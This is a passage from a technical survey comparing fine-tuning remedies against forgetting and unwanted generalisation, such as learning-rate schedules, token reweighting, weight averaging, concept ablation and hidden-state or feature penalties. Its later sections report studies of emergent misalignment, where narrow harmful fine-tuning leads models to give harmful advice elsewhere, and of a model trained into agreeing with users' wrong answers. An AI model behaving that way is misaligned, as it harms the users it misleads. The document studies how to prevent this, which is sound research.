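Researchers can also build the intervention into the loss. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with FACR, a system that recognises pain and emotions from faces. An image network converts a face into a list of numbers $z$, one for each action unit (a facial muscle movement such as lowering the brow). A second part of the model predicts pain from $z$ alone. Here too, the main experiment trains an image model, not a language model.

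Let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in the model's pain score when $z_k$ is set to zero. For pain, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{units}} + \lambda_s\,\underset{k \in C}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0,\ \gamma - \Delta_k) + \lambda_i\,\underset{k \notin C}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\Delta_k^2 .$$

The first term trains the pain prediction, and the second trains $z$ to match labels for the action units. The set $C$ contains the units that should affect the prediction. The third term penalises the model if removing a unit in $C$ lowers the score by less than $\gamma$, and the fourth penalises it if removing a unit outside $C$ changes the score.

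The researchers used 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, training on all but one person and testing on that person, for each person in turn. A standard formula calculates the pain label from six action units, so they knew which units belonged in $C$. Their control kept the first two terms and dropped the last two.

| Measure | Control | FACR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the units used and the six in the formula | 0.08 | 0.57 |
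| Correct response to removing a relevant unit | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Correct response to removing an irrelevant unit | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| AUC for detecting pain | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Agreement rose about sevenfold, while AUC fell by about 4% in relative terms. The control illustrates the objection. Its training labels covered the right action units and it detected pain slightly better, but its predictions hardly relied on those units. However, FACR's loss directly trains the behaviour that the first three rows measure, so the improvement isn't independent evidence of better reasoning. It does show that this behaviour carries over to new people. FACR also sends every prediction through $z$. A loss on one layer of a transformer doesn't guarantee this, since information can often reach the output through other tokens or other directions in the hidden state.

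This method also depends on the designer being right about which content matters. In a test on emotions, Huynh and colleagues shuffled the links between action units and emotions before training, and the resulting model followed the shuffled links (agreement 0.71) more closely than the original ones (0.44). When they used links estimated from noisy labels, only 24% of the units the model relied on were active in the face, compared with 27% without the extra loss terms. When they used an established list of the units involved in each emotion, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% without the extra terms.

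## Simpler remedies compared with internal penalties

Internal penalties and auxiliary losses need extra memory, computation or labels. Several changes to SFT that need fewer resources also reduce forgetting, so a penalty is worth using only if it works better than they do.

### A lower learning rate

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that this prevented most of the loss of general ability, while the model did about as well on the new task. They used two specialised datasets, MedCalc (medical calculations) and ESCI (matching products to shopping searches), because open models did badly on them. The learning rate mattered less when the training responses contained only a label.

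In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared models at the same training loss, because a lower learning rate might reduce forgetting simply by making the model learn less. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations with an assistant, then tested them on six general tasks. At equal training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on these tasks.

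The hidden states of those models had also moved further. Rofin and colleagues measured this with the mean principal angle,

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\,\sigma_i\bigl(Q_0 Q_\theta^\top\bigr),$$

where the rows of $Q_0$ and $Q_\theta$ are the $k$ directions in which the old and new hidden states vary most, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. The angle is zero if both sets of directions span the same space. Like cosine similarity, it measures drift and not degradation, so the evidence of harm here is the lower accuracy.

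To explain the difference, Rofin and colleagues examined single training steps. As they lengthened a step, the angle grew roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ causes drift $c\eta$ and lowers the loss by $g\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}s\eta^2$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $s$ its curvature, or sharpness. The drift per unit of improvement is then

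$$\frac{c}{g - \tfrac{1}{2}s\eta}.$$

With $c = g = s = 1$, this is 1.11 for a step of 0.2 and 2 for a step of 1. Greater sharpness has the same effect as a larger step.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness rises when they do. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting and hidden-state drift after fine-tuning rose steeply at the same point. This may explain why Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. The evidence is a correlation, because Rofin and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining with a different schedule.

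A low learning rate can't remove every distortion. The two-feature model, trained with infinitely small steps, still output 0.786 instead of 1 on the unseen input.

### Giving less weight to unlikely tokens

Because a small learning rate left some forgetting, Lin and colleagues also proposed token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which reduces the influence of target tokens that the model considers unlikely. In the version that *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token's loss has the weight

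$$w_t = \max\bigl(p_t^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\bigr),$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the target token. The constant $\tau$ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the current batch.

In ordinary SFT, the size of the gradient on a target token's logit is proportional to $1 - p_t$, so a token with a probability of 0.02 gets a gradient about five times as large as one with a probability of 0.8. With TALR and $\tau = 1$, the less likely token's gradient is about an eighth as large as the other's.

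TALR balanced old and new abilities better than a weight penalty, LoRA, weight averaging or FLOW, which gives more weight to easy examples. No method removed the trade-off completely.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the harm to a narrower group of tokens, those where the model confidently predicts a different token. Leaving these out of the loss greatly reduced the decline in general ability. The paper's own method adjusts each token's loss according to the entropy of the model's prediction.

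### Tasks with a lot of unfamiliar content

A token can also be unlikely because it contains something the model needs to learn. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on facts about 200 invented authors, so no pretrained model could already know them. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions about the authors and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

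| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| Weight penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
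| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models learned much less. TALR led to more forgetting and less learning than the small learning rate. These results differ from Lin and colleagues', probably because of the data. In Lin and colleagues' datasets, the models already gave high probabilities to most target tokens, so models trained with small steps and lower weights had less to learn. Chen and colleagues also found that a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on the new task.

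FINCH is Prashant and colleagues' own method. It makes the learning rate depend on the current loss. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rate at step $i$ is

$$\eta_i = \frac{r}{\sqrt{m_i}},$$

where $r$ is a constant that the developer chooses and $m_i$ is a running average of the training loss. The rate also has a fixed maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the maximum first. The formula comes from a theorem which, under smoothness assumptions, bounds the forgetting in one step by

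$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The schedule keeps the first term about the same at every step. Since this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the schedule is the best one.

Across two models and three tasks, the changes on the general benchmarks added up to −61.9 points with SFT and −3.9 with FINCH. Rofin and colleagues found that differences in hidden-state drift between learning rates mostly arise early in training, which may be why small early steps help so much. Prashant and colleagues did not measure hidden states, and their table includes only two versions of ordinary SFT. A learning rate between those two might give a better balance than either.

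### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT in that experiment. Prashant and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest new-task accuracy for each method, so they may have averaged a model that had changed more than the one in the SFT row.

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that averaging helped, and argue that it works better than regularisation alone. After fine-tuning has produced the weights $\theta$, they combine them with the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

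$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\tau)\,\theta_0 + \tau\,\theta .$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the fine-tuned model. Their theory concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples, but one weight is enough to show the idea. Suppose the average squared error of the pretrained weight on the new task is $\zeta$. Fine-tuning removes this error but adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$ because the training data are noisy. The expected squared error of the average is

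$$(1-\tau)^2\zeta + \tau^2\sigma^2 .$$

If $\zeta = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the pretrained weight has an error of 1 and the fine-tuned weight an error of 0.25. With $\tau = 0.8$, the average has an error of 0.2, so it is better than the fine-tuned weight even on the new task.

A penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights also leaves a weight partway between its pretrained value and the value it would reach without the penalty. For a single weight, the penalty and averaging can produce exactly the same values. When there are many weights, averaging moves them all back towards their pretrained values by the same fraction, while the penalty mostly limits changes that the data only weakly support.

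Hao and colleagues prove that averaging further reduces the new-task error of a penalised model, but only if the penalty strength is below $\sigma^2/(n\zeta)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. In their linear model, that strength also minimises the new-task error, so averaging cannot reduce this error further once the penalty is well tuned. They also prove that averaging reduces the sum of the old-task and new-task errors for penalties up to twice that strength.

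They tested the idea by fine-tuning three models on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on distance from the old weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
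| Penalty on size, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Both averaged versions were also trained with a penalty, so the results show that averaging helps when added to a penalty, but not whether averaging alone works better than a penalty. They also don't show how averaging compares with a hidden-state penalty, because both penalties apply to weights. In Llama-3-8B, averaged models had a better balance between MT-Bench and two tests of general knowledge and common sense, especially when $\tau$ was above 0.5.

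### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) changes the hidden states during training without a penalty. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stop a model from relying on a concept the developer doesn't want it to use.

One way to find a concept's directions is to fine-tune a model normally, subtract the original model's hidden states from the new ones, and calculate the main directions of the difference. Another is to use SAE features. In both cases, a person reads the texts on which each direction is most active and selects the directions that represent unwanted concepts. Both methods need only the training data or the fine-tuned model's responses to general prompts, not examples of the situations in which the model might go wrong.

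They then fine-tune the original model again, replacing each hidden state $h$ at the chosen layers with

$$\tilde h = h - VV^\top h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the selected directions, at right angles to one another and with length 1. If $h = (3, 2)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, later layers receive $(0, 2)$. They stop removing the directions after training, so the finished model runs normally.

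With a penalty, a model can still use an unwanted direction if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. CAFT removes the direction during training, so using it can't lower the loss. CAFT also doesn't train the model to match its original hidden states, so the rest of the representation can change freely.

The main test of CAFT concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly elsewhere, for example by giving harmful personal advice. CAFT reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Ablating random directions reduced misalignment less. Models trained on fewer examples were also more misaligned than CAFT models that were equally likely to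 write insecure code, so CAFT's benefit did not come just from learning less.

CAFT also helped on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue gave the right answer throughout training. In tests where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. But the method depends on finding the right directions. It failed when the wanted and unwanted concepts were two closely related points of grammar. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, an earlier version of the work by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, reports success in 12 of 16 pairings of wanted and unwanted concepts. Training could also encode the same concept in directions that the researchers did not remove.

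### Hidden-state penalties against data mixing and output penalties

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared a hidden-state penalty directly with simpler methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep its answers to other questions harmless, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The simplest method, mixing these examples into the training data, slightly increased misalignment on general questions. Giving the examples more weight reduced the misalignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples and DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers both gave a better balance between reducing misalignment and learning the task. The hidden-state penalty, which covered every layer, did not match either.

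One likely reason for the difference between mixing and the KL penalty is that mixed examples teach a particular set of answers, while the KL penalty keeps the original probability of every possible next token. Mixing worked better with a more varied set of safety examples. It had also worked well in Minder and colleagues' experiments, where mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace of narrow fine-tuning.

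The hidden-state penalty did better in a second experiment. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to calculate greatest common divisors, partly from conversations in which users suggested an answer. All the suggestions in the data were correct, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The protective examples were corrections of false claims about capital cities.

Here the hidden-state penalty and the KL penalty both looked promising, but gradient projection did best. It changes each training step instead of the loss. If $g$ is the gradient for the new task and $a$ is the gradient for the protective examples, training uses

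$$g - \frac{g\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a .$$

A small step in this direction leaves the loss on the protective examples almost unchanged. The results varied considerably across six training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

The protective examples also had to be related to the behaviour at risk. Only corrections of wrong divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong divisors. This is a problem for any penalty that compares the old and new models on a chosen set of inputs, whether it compares outputs or hidden states.

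### A penalty on selected features

An internal penalty did beat an output penalty when researchers first identified what to protect. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at layer 20 that control emergent misalignment. They kept 20 features that passed two tests. Steering the original model along the feature's direction made it misaligned, and steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction made it less misaligned.

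Their penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\ z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\ z_k^{0} - z_k)^2 .$$

$z_k$ and $z_k^0$ are the values of feature $k$ in the new and original models. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. Training averages this penalty over the response tokens.

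The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 40% with ordinary SFT to 21% with a moderate penalty. A very strong penalty lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of harmful training data, one intermediate strength cut misalignment by 93%, but it raised incoherence by 2.7 points and reduced performance on the training task by 4% in relative terms. At similar task performance, the internal penalty reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty did. Penalising random features gave little or no benefit.

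This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' work on function vectors, where the penalty covered ten attention heads identified by intervention. Azarbal and colleagues instead penalised all hidden-state changes equally, which may be why an output penalty did better in their medical experiment.

Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs of training, even with a strong penalty and with the layers after layer 20 frozen. Replacing the model's layer-20 hidden states with the original model's removed the misalignment again, so the harmful signal still passed through that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

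### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies compares a hidden-state penalty with a tuned learning rate. Lin and colleagues and Prashant and colleagues tested lower learning rates but no hidden-state penalty. The main comparisons by Hao and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have no tuned learning-rate baseline. For CAFT, kh4dien and colleagues tested shorter training, a related control that doesn't replace a tuned learning-rate baseline. Smaller steps alone might therefore provide part of the benefit in these studies.

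The table covers these remedies and the simpler ones from earlier experiments. Evidence about causal function means that researchers intervened on the model's internal computation and observed a change in behaviour.

| Remedy | What it constrains | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Size of every step | Can learn less of the new task | Accuracy, hidden-state drift |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | Size of steps when the loss is high | One setting to tune | Accuracy |
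| Token reweighting | Influence of unlikely tokens | Slow learning of new facts | Accuracy |
| Loss masking | Which output tokens count | Can learn less of the new task | Accuracy, valid reasoning traces |
| Probing before fine-tuning | Starting output layer | A short extra training stage | Accuracy, hidden-state drift |
| Training only middle layers | Which layers can change | A search for the best layers | Accuracy, small changes in perplexity |
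| Weight averaging | Final distance from the old weights | A copy of the old weights and a choice of $\tau$ | Accuracy and graded answers |
| Data mixing | Outputs on the added examples | Suitable examples and extra training | Behaviour, and a smaller hidden-state trace after narrow training |
| Output (KL) penalty | Output probabilities on chosen inputs | Outputs from the old model | Accuracy and behaviour |
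| General hidden-state penalty | Hidden states on chosen inputs | Hidden states from the old model, and a choice of layers | Accuracy, drift, newly trained linear layers |
| Penalty on selected features | Harmful movement of a few features | An SAE, a search by intervention and a copy of the old model | Behaviour and causal function |
| Concept ablation | Access to chosen directions during training | Finding and interpreting the directions | Behaviour, with interventions during training and random directions as a control |
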